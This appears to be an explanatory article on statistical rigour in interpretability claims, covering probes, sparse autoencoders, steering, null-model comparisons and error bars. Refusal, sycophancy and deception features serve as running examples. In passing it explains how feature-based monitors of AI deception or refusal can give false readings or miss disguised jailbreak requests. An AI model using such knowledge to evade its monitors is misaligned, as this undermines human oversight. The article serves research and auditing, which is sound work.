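# Reporting uncertainty in claims about what an AI model internally represents

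## What is claimed when a model is said to represent something?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They, and auditors who use their tools, often report that a model "represents" a concept such as refusal, deception or the belief that someone is testing it. People increasingly use these findings to make decisions about safety. Like any measurement, the findings carry uncertainty, but the field has no settled vocabulary for stating it, partly because the word "represents" covers several different claims.

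Developers design the training process for a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, but the network learns its own methods for answering questions, which need not resemble human ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model. But they lack a translation of those numbers into concepts, and any proposed translation is a hypothesis.

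### The basic terms

Before a chat model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which recomputes them. A token's list at a given layer is called an **activation**. It usually has thousands of numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

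A **feature** is a direction, or some other part of the model's activation space, that researchers claim stands for a concept. If activations lie further along some direction for requests the model refuses than for requests it answers, that direction is a candidate refusal feature. However, researchers use the word loosely. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) find that researchers apply it to single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and the nodes of a circuit.

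A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. For example, they collect activations from many requests, label each one "refused" or "answered", and fit a weighted sum of each activation's values to predict the label. They then check that it also predicts the label on requests held back from training. The probe receives only the activation, not the request.

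A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few candidate features from a large dictionary. Training penalizes it for using too many features at once. Researchers then look at which texts activate a given feature, and if most of them are harmful requests, they may name it "refusal". A language model often writes the name, and an **automated interpretability score** measures how well another language model can use that description to predict when the feature is active.

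The remaining methods change the model's computation. In **steering**, researchers add or subtract a multiple of the refusal direction in the activations and check whether the model's behavior changes, for example whether it starts refusing requests for cake recipes. In **ablation**, they remove or blank out the direction or component and check whether the model now complies with the bomb request. In **activation patching**, they copy an activation from the run on the bomb request into the same place in the run on the cake request. If the model then refuses to give the recipe, that activation affects refusal.

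A **circuit** is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. A refusal circuit might include components that respond to harmful content and others that raise the probability of an opening such as "I can't help with that".

### Four claims under one verb

The claim that a model represents refusal means, at its weakest, that an outside classifier, or probe, can decode refusal from the model's activations. A successful probe establishes this, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. For example, if most of the refused requests in the data mention weapons, a probe can predict refusal quite well from a layer that only encodes the topic, even though nothing at that layer decides whether to refuse.

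A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that its behaviour would change if the information did. High probe accuracy is poor evidence that it does. Joshi and colleagues cite 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues that found no correlation between how well a probe can extract a property and how much the property matters to the model's task.

Calling something "*the* refusal direction" also claims that it carries refusal and nothing else. But concepts that occur together in the test data are hard to tell apart inside the model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature that someone labels "honesty" after comparing honest with dishonest texts. If the honest texts were also more formal, "formality" fits the feature just as well. The label therefore depends on the texts compared as well as on the feature, and a different set of texts might have led to a different label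 for the same direction.

Finally, the claim may concern a single occasion, for example that the model registered a particular request as one to refuse. Auditors often want claims of this sort because they have a particular transcript and want to know whether the model was deceiving anyone in it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains why inferring this from an activation is less direct than it seems. Information in the statistical sense is a relation between quantities that vary, so a single activation carries none. It becomes informative only under a decoding scheme, which researchers learn from a population of activations. Harding therefore measures the information in one activation by how certain a probe's output is, whether or not that output is correct. A strong reading on one transcript therefore indicates the probe's confidence,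 and its accuracy depends on how closely the transcript resembles the data researchers used to fit the probe.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort these claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who divides causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. Observing that two things go together answers a question of association. Changing one and watching the other answers a question of intervention. The top rung holds counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in one particular case had something been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their worked example is refusal:

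| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | A classifier can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
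| Counterfactual | For one request on which a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused refusal? | In this run, that change would have caused refusal | The same holds for other requests |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into doing what its developers trained it to refuse.)

The first question is whether knowing the activation h changes the probability of refusal y (whether p(y | h) differs from p(y)). The second replaces h with do(h), meaning the experimenter sets the activation instead of observing it. The distinction matters because of confounding. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activation and the refusal, making them correlated even if neither causes the other. Setting the activation directly rules out that explanation.

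Intervention still leaves much unknown about what a model represents. A steering vector that reliably produces refusal lets its user control that behaviour, but the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may depend on a shortcut that plays no part in the model's ordinary computation. A patching experiment shows that a component is sufficient to change the output under the conditions tested, but not that it is necessary, since another pathway may be able to have the same effect.

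Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable at present. In Pearl's account, answering a counterfactual question takes three steps: infer from the observed run which background factors produced it, make the change, then compute the new outcome with those factors held fixed. They argue that standard patching performs only the second step, and that most findings described as counterfactual are actually interventional.

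This seems too strict in one respect. A patient cannot both take and skip a drug on the same morning, but a network can process the same request twice. A researcher who fixes the random choices used in generating text can edit one activation and see what the same run would have produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats a network, together with the inputs of interest, as a complete causal model of itself. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test than those about activations, because the rerun cannot show whether the edit changed the model's registering of harm, its tone, its guess about the user, or some blend of these.

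The ladder also has no rung for the claim that a direction carries refusal and nothing else. Experiments of the right type may still not single out one explanation, because several directions or circuits can produce the same results. This second requirement, that the available kind of evidence could single out one explanation given enough data, is called identifiability.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often published wording claims more than its evidence supports, placing the method and wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on the ladder. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method (95% confidence interval, roughly 44% to 63%), and 12.4% were two rungs too high, typically because a paper used a verb such as "encodes" for a probing result. Language models did the annotation, with human checks on part of it, and agreed only moderately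 with one another. The models also scored a hedged "may encode" as if it were a flat "encodes". When the team set aside gaps that came only from conventional phrasing, the 53.5% figure fell to 47.0%. They present the result as a measure of how readers could misread the literature, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

The count also depends on always placing "represents" and "encodes" on the top rung. Many researchers use the words more casually, to mean that a probe works. Whether the stricter reading is fair depends on what it takes for one thing to represent another, which philosophers of cognitive science have written about at length.

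### What philosophers require of a representation

In machine learning, people often call any internal state of a network a representation. This use is harmless but uninformative, because it implies that every model represents everything it processes. Harding wants a sense of the word that can explain behaviour, and proposes three conditions: the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding expects different theories to combine these conditions differently, and does not claim that they define representation.

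Each condition comes with a test. For information, the measure is mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average error (its cross-entropy loss) can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a good probe guarantees a minimum of information. If half the requests in a collection end in refusal, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about refusal. The guarantee runs in one direction only. A probe that fails may simply be a bad probe, and its failure does not show that the information is missing.

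To test whether a model uses some information, researchers damage that information and see whether performance suffers. Harding sets two demands on the intervention, both hard to meet. It should make every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows which way of reading the activation the rest of the model relies on, and it should leave the readings of all other properties roughly unchanged. Performance must also suffer in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a much higher probability than "are". If the two become equally likely once researchers have removed the information about singular and plural, the model was using that information. If the model switches from "is" to "was", the intervention has changed something else.

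Researchers can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activation and checking whether the model's behavior improves. This test distinguishes two failures that look the same from the outside. Suppose a model explains how to build a bomb because the request was disguised as a chemistry lesson. The model may have a feature for harmful requests that took the wrong value this time, or it may have no such feature. If it has the feature, moving the activation towards "harmful" and changing nothing else should restore the refusal. The difference matters to an auditor because a monitor built on the feature would have missed this request in the first case, while in the second there would be no feature to monitor.

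Herrmann and Levinstein ask the narrower question of when an internal state counts as a belief. They want to find the mechanism, if there is one, by which a model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to produce its output. They set four requirements, each a matter of degree. The state should be accurate on matters where one would expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation receive opposite values and a paraphrase receives the same value as the original. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works across subjects such as geography and arithmetic. Finally, the model should use the state as one uses a belief.

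Herrmann and Levinstein base their case for coherence on experiments. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy, on data that contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. The probes had therefore picked up something other than truth. By this standard, a claim that a model believes it is being tested should also hold up under negation and rewording before anyone accepts it.

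The two accounts overlap a good deal. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information condition, and both accounts require that the model use the representation, although Herrmann and Levinstein think use is harder to establish for beliefs. If researchers change a model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, they know which verb form should follow. But a true belief helps both an honest speaker and a liar, so the effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in Harding's list because they concern truth rather than grammar.

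Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a representation must be capable of error. Harding includes misrepresentation because a theory that explains a model's successes by what it represents ought to explain its failures too. Herrmann and Levinstein call the condition redundant for their purposes, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects it. In his example, a driver who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. So success and failure depend on how a system uses its representation as well as on whether the representation is correct. Whether misrepresentation is possible also depends on what "information" means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024)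 notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing meant only carrying information in that sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Mutual information is a statistical average, so it allows for error in individual cases.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and a representation should likewise help explain behaviour wherever the concept is relevant. He instead requires the internal state to help cause *robust* behaviour, meaning behaviour that would persist if circumstances changed slightly, including in ways the system never encounters.

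This second dispute matters more in practice to someone reading a claim about refusal. Everyone in the debate agrees that decoding alone is not enough, and a study that tests for information and use will look much the same whether or not it lists misrepresentation as a condition. But a finding in Harding's sense holds for a stated task, such as refusing a given collection of harmful English requests, while a finding in Yetman's sense is a prediction about other phrasings, languages and settings, and so needs evidence from more than one collection of prompts. When a paper says "the model represents refusal" without naming a task, readers may take the claim in Yetman's broader sense, though the evidence is usually for Harding's narrower one.

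### Estimands, and four ways to fail

Statisticians use the term **estimand** for the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, as distinct from the method that estimates it and the number the method returns. One estimand for refusal is the accuracy with which the best linear probe at layer 15 separates refused from answered requests in a named population of prompts, which measures how well refusal can be decoded. Another is the average change in the probability of refusal, over the same prompts, when researchers remove a given direction at that layer, which measures how much the model uses that direction. Either could be high while the other was low, yet papers regularly describe both as "the model represents refusal".

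With the estimand stated, it becomes possible to say how a claim about it might go wrong. Méloux and colleagues distinguish four failures:

- **Estimation error.** The result would have come out differently with another random seed, dataset or setting, or the researchers tried many candidate features without correcting for the number of tries.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the model badly, as it might if researchers looked for one refusal direction in a model that uses several interacting ones.
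- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, and the method reports one of them.
- **Mismatch between estimand and claim.** The study measured one quantity and its authors describe another, for instance when they present successful decoding as evidence that the network computes the concept.

Ordinary statistical methods can deal with estimation error. Méloux and colleagues expect comparisons with networks that lack the feature to expose much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. They consider non-identifiability the deepest of the four problems because a more precise estimate does not remove it.

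## Would the method find the feature in a network that lacks it?

Researchers can check a claimed feature by running the same method on a network that cannot contain it. If the method gives a similar score there, the original score is poor evidence for the feature. A **null model** is a system built to lack the feature for this comparison. The best-known demonstration is a brain-imaging study of a fish.

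### The dead salmon

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a signal related to blood flow in each. Researchers test every voxel separately for a change in signal during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion those people were feeling. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce such a change less than once in a thousand tests. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed, including several clustered inside the salmon's brain cavity.

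Even with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests produce about eight false alarms on average. Neighbouring voxels also have similar signals, so false alarms tend to cluster and can look like brain regions. When Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests, they found no significant voxels. One correction limits the probability of even a single false alarm (the family-wise error rate), and the other limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results (the false discovery rate). They still found none when they relaxed the limits to 25%.

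All the major fMRI software packages already offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* used them, but only 9 of 42 at one conference poster session did.

### Sentiment in a random network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues did the equivalent with BERT, an early language model. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. First they tested the main directions along which each layer's activations varied for a correlation with the review's sentiment, positive or negative. They used a 5% threshold without correcting for the number of tests, and some directions passed. Then they trained a probe on each layer, and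 the probes also predicted sentiment better than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing.

They deliberately left out the correction to copy the salmon analysis, and they expect that it would remove the individual correlations. But a probe can succeed on a random network for reasons other than chance. Even with random weights, the network turns each word into its own list of numbers, so a sentence containing "dreadful" gets different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn which activations go with which label. The probe can then decode sentiment even though the network has not learned to compute it.

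In a larger experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 review sentences, using the trained BERT and 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a margin so wide that no correction for multiple comparisons would change the result. But no layer did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers tended to do better.

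A layer can carry information even when a probe scores no higher on it than on a null model. When the team probed BERT for parts of speech, only the middle layers scored higher than the random copies, but the other layers still carried the information. Much of it was already in the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that the network starts from) and survived a pass through random layers. In a small model called Pythia-160m, trained layers did score higher than random ones when probed for geography. The embeddings of place names alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. Random layers on top of those embeddings reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the model does learn something about geography in its later layers, but comparing the probe's score only with guessing would greatly overstate how much.

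In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing probes on control tasks, which give each word a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang suggested reporting how much better a probe does on the real task than on the control task, a gap they called selectivity. A very flexible probe may do well on both, in which case its accuracy reflects its own ability to memorise more than what the network represents.

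### Automated scores for random networks

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders do not start from labels that researchers supply, so they might be expected to find little in a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions. In the first, they redrew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model as it stood before training. To create a case with nothing to interpret, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

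Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on all of these and computed automated interpretability scores for 100 features from each. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite work from 2023 in which these scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

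This is probably because a random network still treats each word consistently. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday", for example, and such a feature is easy to describe and predict. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In the randomised models, features at every layer tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those features represented something more abstract.

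So the trained and random networks do differ, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. But the standard score does not capture the difference, which limits what we can conclude from a high score. In an audit, for example, a "deception" feature that responds only to the word "lie" might score as well as one that represents deception.

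### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
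- **Frozen encoder.** Random encoder weights fix which inputs tend to activate each feature. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.)

The main comparison used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and dictionaries of about 74,000 features. On automated interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs 0.90. On sparse probing, which tests how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as a news story's topic, the baselines scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50. On causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72. This test transfers feature values from one input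 to another so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still completes other facts about Paris correctly.

If an SAE with random directions scores 0.69, a trained SAE's score of 0.72 is weak evidence that training has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that probing scores are high partly because the dictionary is so large that a few of its tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance. Some voxels in the dead salmon's brain scan appeared active for the same reason.

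Despite these near-ties, trained SAEs were significantly better than random ones in 21 of 30 comparisons across models and layers on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on how accurately they reconstructed the activations. Each comparison used three training runs, too few to treat the remaining cases as real ties. The headline figures also make the baselines look stronger than they are, because the 0.69 on probing belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 on editing to the soft-frozen one. The frozen decoder scored only about 0.55 on editing.

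The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started at right angles to a real feature could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, so training could still build much of the feature into the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows only 18 degrees. Editing then fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, so most of the performance did not depend on the extra freedom.

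They also tested recovery directly, on artificial activations made by adding up known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200 true features, mainly the most common ones, while still explaining 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. The team presents these results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

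### Steering in random directions

Steering experiments need a different kind of null, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. In a story-writing experiment from *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the target measure by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. The direction taken from a probe had far larger effects, so the finding held, but measuring those effects only against an unsteered model would have misstated their size. However, when *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated activations within a plane defined by two random directions, five of six models showed little or no effect.

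Raj (2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*) ran a broader set of controls. Raj steered four open models towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each steering direction was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and activations for answers that did not. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 14.4). For each combination, Raj compared the steering direction with three kinds of control: 20 random directions of the same length, 20 directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random directions scaled to disrupt the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering direction did. The average effect of each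 kind of control was close to zero, so neither the size of the change to the activations nor general disruption explains the result.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used many more draws, and its results were less conclusive. It tested one anti-sycophancy direction in the model Qwen3-14B against 320 directions from each of three families, all scaled to cause the same disruption on neutral prompts. Ordinary random directions produced 26.5% of the real direction's effect on average, and none matched it. But this test is easy to pass, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the real direction was compared with directions almost unrelated to it. The real direction also beat the second family, random directions drawn from the eight main directions in which activations vary.

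For the third family, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the direction from the same pairs of examples but randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of the 320 resulting directions had a larger effect than the real one, so the real direction missed the study's preset 1% threshold (p = 0.016 after correction). All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. If the pairs differ mainly along one line, randomly swapping the labels often reproduces that line, in either orientation. Failing to beat such near-copies is therefore weak evidence against the real direction.

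In Raj's shuffled-label control, forward and backward copies of a direction would cancel out in an average, so the spread of the control results is more informative than their mean. Raj does compare each steering effect with the 97.5th percentile of its controls, but calls this comparison descriptive because 20 draws are too few for a calibrated test.

Luo and colleagues also found that directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the sycophancy direction they tested had 73% of its effect. A direction can therefore beat random directions even when many others work nearly as well, so beating them doesn't establish that it is *the* sycophancy direction.

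### Which null model excludes what

Each null model keeps some properties of the original and destroys others, so a researcher has to choose one that matches the rival explanation in question.

| Null model | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The text and the network's architecture produce the result without any training |
| One re-initialised block | The feature comes from elsewhere, and this block only passes it on |
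| Randomly rotated activations | The particular neurons or direction named are no more special than any others |
| Shuffled labels | The method would fit any labelling of these inputs |
| Early training checkpoint | The result reflects simple patterns that the network learned before it acquired the behaviour |
| Random steering direction | Any push of the same size would have the same effect |

A poorly chosen null can make the test meaningless. For example, rotating activations preserves every distance and angle between them, so a newly trained linear probe should do about as well on the rotated activations as on the originals. Rotation is a useful null for claims about individual neurons or a direction fixed in advance, but not for the claim that some linear probe can decode a concept.

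Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights can be too easy a test. Training gives a network many features, so an "honesty" probe that actually detects formality could still score much higher on the trained network than on the random one. A stricter control would be a trained network that lacks only the concept in question, but researchers rarely have one.

### How many null runs are enough?

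Suppose a researcher runs the whole method on B null models and records a score each time. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real network as one more run. If it were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 scores. With 20 null runs, it would come first by chance once in 21 times, so beating all 20 gives p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With fewer than 19 null runs, the p-value cannot reach that threshold, however large the effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for instance, uses five random steering vectors, which is enough to show that its results are stable across vectors but could not give a p-value below 1/6 in this test.

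The calculation assumes that the researcher chose one feature before looking at the scores. Interpretability researchers more often search a whole dictionary for the feature that best matches a concept. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with no connection to the concept, about 819 would still pass a threshold of 0.05. If a search of a dictionary that size returned 1,000 features, about four fifths of them could be there by chance.

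The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. With B null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching this threshold would take about 328,000 runs. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train each SAE on one graphics processor. If every null run required a new SAE, the test would take about 450 years at that rate.

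Researchers can avoid this by repeating the full search on each null model, keeping only the highest score among its 16,384 features, and comparing the best real feature with those scores. If the best real feature beats the highest scores from all 20 null runs, p is again 1/21. This p-value now accounts for the search, because each null run had just as many chances to produce a high score by luck. The number of runs needed no longer depends on the size of the dictionary. Researchers also don't have to decide which feature of a null network corresponds to feature 512 of the real one, a question that usually has no answer when each network has its own SAE.

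The null runs have to repeat everything the researcher tried. If the original search covered ten layers and three sets of prompts, a null search of one layer and one set will make the real result look too good. Many nulls take little enough compute to make this practical. Méloux and colleagues point out that shuffling labels, rotating activations or re-initialising a block requires no retraining of the language model, and often takes no more compute than running it once.

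Comparing highest scores guards against even one false alarm, so it will miss features whose connection to the concept is real but weak. Someone who wants a list of candidates may prefer to control the false discovery rate and accept that, say, 5% of the list will be wrong. According to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), none of the usual ways of validating SAE features controls this rate, whether researchers read examples by hand, score descriptions automatically, intervene on features or correlate them with labels. The paper proposes a statistical method called knockoffs. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label, then keeps only the features that clearly outperform their copies.

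A researcher can also search for a feature on one set of data and test the best-scoring one on another. The feature is then fixed before the test, so 20 null runs are enough without any correction. Using separate data also addresses a problem that Bennett and colleagues distinguish from multiple comparisons. The best score in a search is usually partly due to luck, so the data used for the search will exaggerate the feature's effect even if the effect is real. Raj chose layers and strengths on one set of questions and tested them on another. The average effect was 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second, so selection inflated the effect very little in that study.

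## What should the error bars cover?

A null model shows whether a score is too high to have come from a network that lacks the feature, while an error bar shows how much the result would change if someone did the study again. If a team reports that its probe detects deception with 80% accuracy, give or take 5 points, the range could mean that new test prompts would probably give a figure between 75% and 85%, or that retraining the probe would. In its author checklist, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces, the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks researchers to state which of these sources of variation their error bars capture.

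An interpretability study has many parts that someone could redo:

| What is redone | What a narrow error bar would mean |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Other prompts of the same kind would give a similar result |
| Sampled responses | The model's random choices while writing make little difference |
| Contrast inputs | Comparing the bomb request with something other than a cake recipe would give a similar result |
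| Training seed of the probe or SAE | Retraining from a different random start would find the same feature |
| Text corpus | The feature looks the same in other collections of text |
| Explaining model | Another language model would describe the feature about as well |
| Judge | Another grader would score the descriptions or responses similarly |
| Analysis settings | Other reasonable thresholds and formulas would lead to the same finding |

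Prompts, responses and seeds are random draws, so a researcher can take more of them and calculate how much the average would vary. The researcher chooses the judges and analysis settings, such as thresholds, rather than sampling them at random, so the simplest way to show their effect is to report the result under each reasonable alternative.

### Responses that share a prompt

If a probe correctly classifies a proportion p of n independent cases, the standard error of that proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of p. For a probe that is right on 80% of 200 responses, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points and the interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%.

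Now suppose the 200 responses came from only 40 prompts, with five responses to each. If the probe misreads one response to a prompt, it will probably misread the others too, so the 200 cases are not independent. In the extreme case, where the probe's readings for each prompt are either all right or all wrong, the team effectively has 40 cases. The standard error is then 6.3 points and the interval runs from 68% to 92%.

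Most data fall between these extremes. The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, which here are prompts. An ICC of 0 means that responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and an ICC of 1 means that responses to the same prompt always agree. With m responses per prompt, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1) × ICC). An ICC of 0.5 would give the probe a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from 70% to 90%.

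Social scientists have long used such clustered standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought them to language-model testing with a formula that also handles groups of unequal size:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cases i and j in the same group. If scores within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times as large on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, but only 1.10 times on another reading test. The calculation is now easy to run: *evalci* (2026) is a software library that does it for evaluation data, using methods that are decades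 old.

Interpretability datasets often contain groups of related examples, because researchers fill names into a few prompt templates or write several paraphrases of each request. The dependence is especially strong when a probe reads every token, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. Fifty responses may yield 10,000 activations, but for a claim about responses, the effective sample size is much closer to 50.

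Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from the randomness of each response. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the second part. In Miller's worked example, where the prompts range evenly in difficulty from impossible to trivial, even an unlimited number of responses per prompt would remove only two thirds of the variance, and reducing the rest would require more prompts.

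Researchers can measure the effect of steering or ablation more precisely, with little extra work, by running the same prompts with and without the intervention and computing the standard error of the per-prompt differences. Some prompts draw refusals far more often than others whether or not the researcher intervenes, and taking differences largely cancels out this variation.

### The bootstrap

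These formulas apply to averages, and no simple formula gives the standard error of a circuit. The **bootstrap** can handle such results by using the data at hand as a stand-in for the population they came from. With the 40 prompts above, it works like this:

1. Draw 40 prompts at random from the 40, returning each one before drawing the next. Some prompts will come up several times and others not at all.
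2. Bring along all five responses to each prompt, once for every time that prompt came up.
3. Run the analysis on this resample and record the result.
4. Repeat many times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Step 2 accounts for the clustering. *MisleadQA* (2026), a study of how misleading context affects language models, uses 10,000 resamples and draws sources of questions instead of individual questions. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) likewise keeps all measurements of one test item together, and notes that this remains valid however strongly those measurements depend on each other. In that study the ICCs were all below 0.08, so the correction made little difference.

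The interval covers more sources of uncertainty when step 3 repeats more of the analysis. If the researcher trains the probe once and resamples only the test prompts, the interval doesn't include the variation that would come from training the probe on a different set of prompts. To include that variation, the researcher also has to resample the training prompts and refit the probe each time. The researcher must separate the training and test prompts before any resampling, or copies of the same prompt will end up in both sets and inflate the accuracy.

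Neither the formula nor the bootstrap is reliable on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, showed that the usual formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), work for benchmarks with thousands of questions but tend to give error bars that are much too small for smaller, specialised ones. If a probe gets 20 out of 20 cases right, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and so does the bootstrap, since every resample also contains only correct answers. A 95% Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely runs from about 84% to almost 100%. Audits are especially affected because they often rely on a few dozen transcripts.

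### How stable are circuits?

The most thorough use of the bootstrap in interpretability so far is *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), which studies circuits in three small language models on three standard tasks. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" and should choose a later year. Another tests whether the model picks the right person as the recipient of an action, and the third tests whether its verb agrees with its subject.

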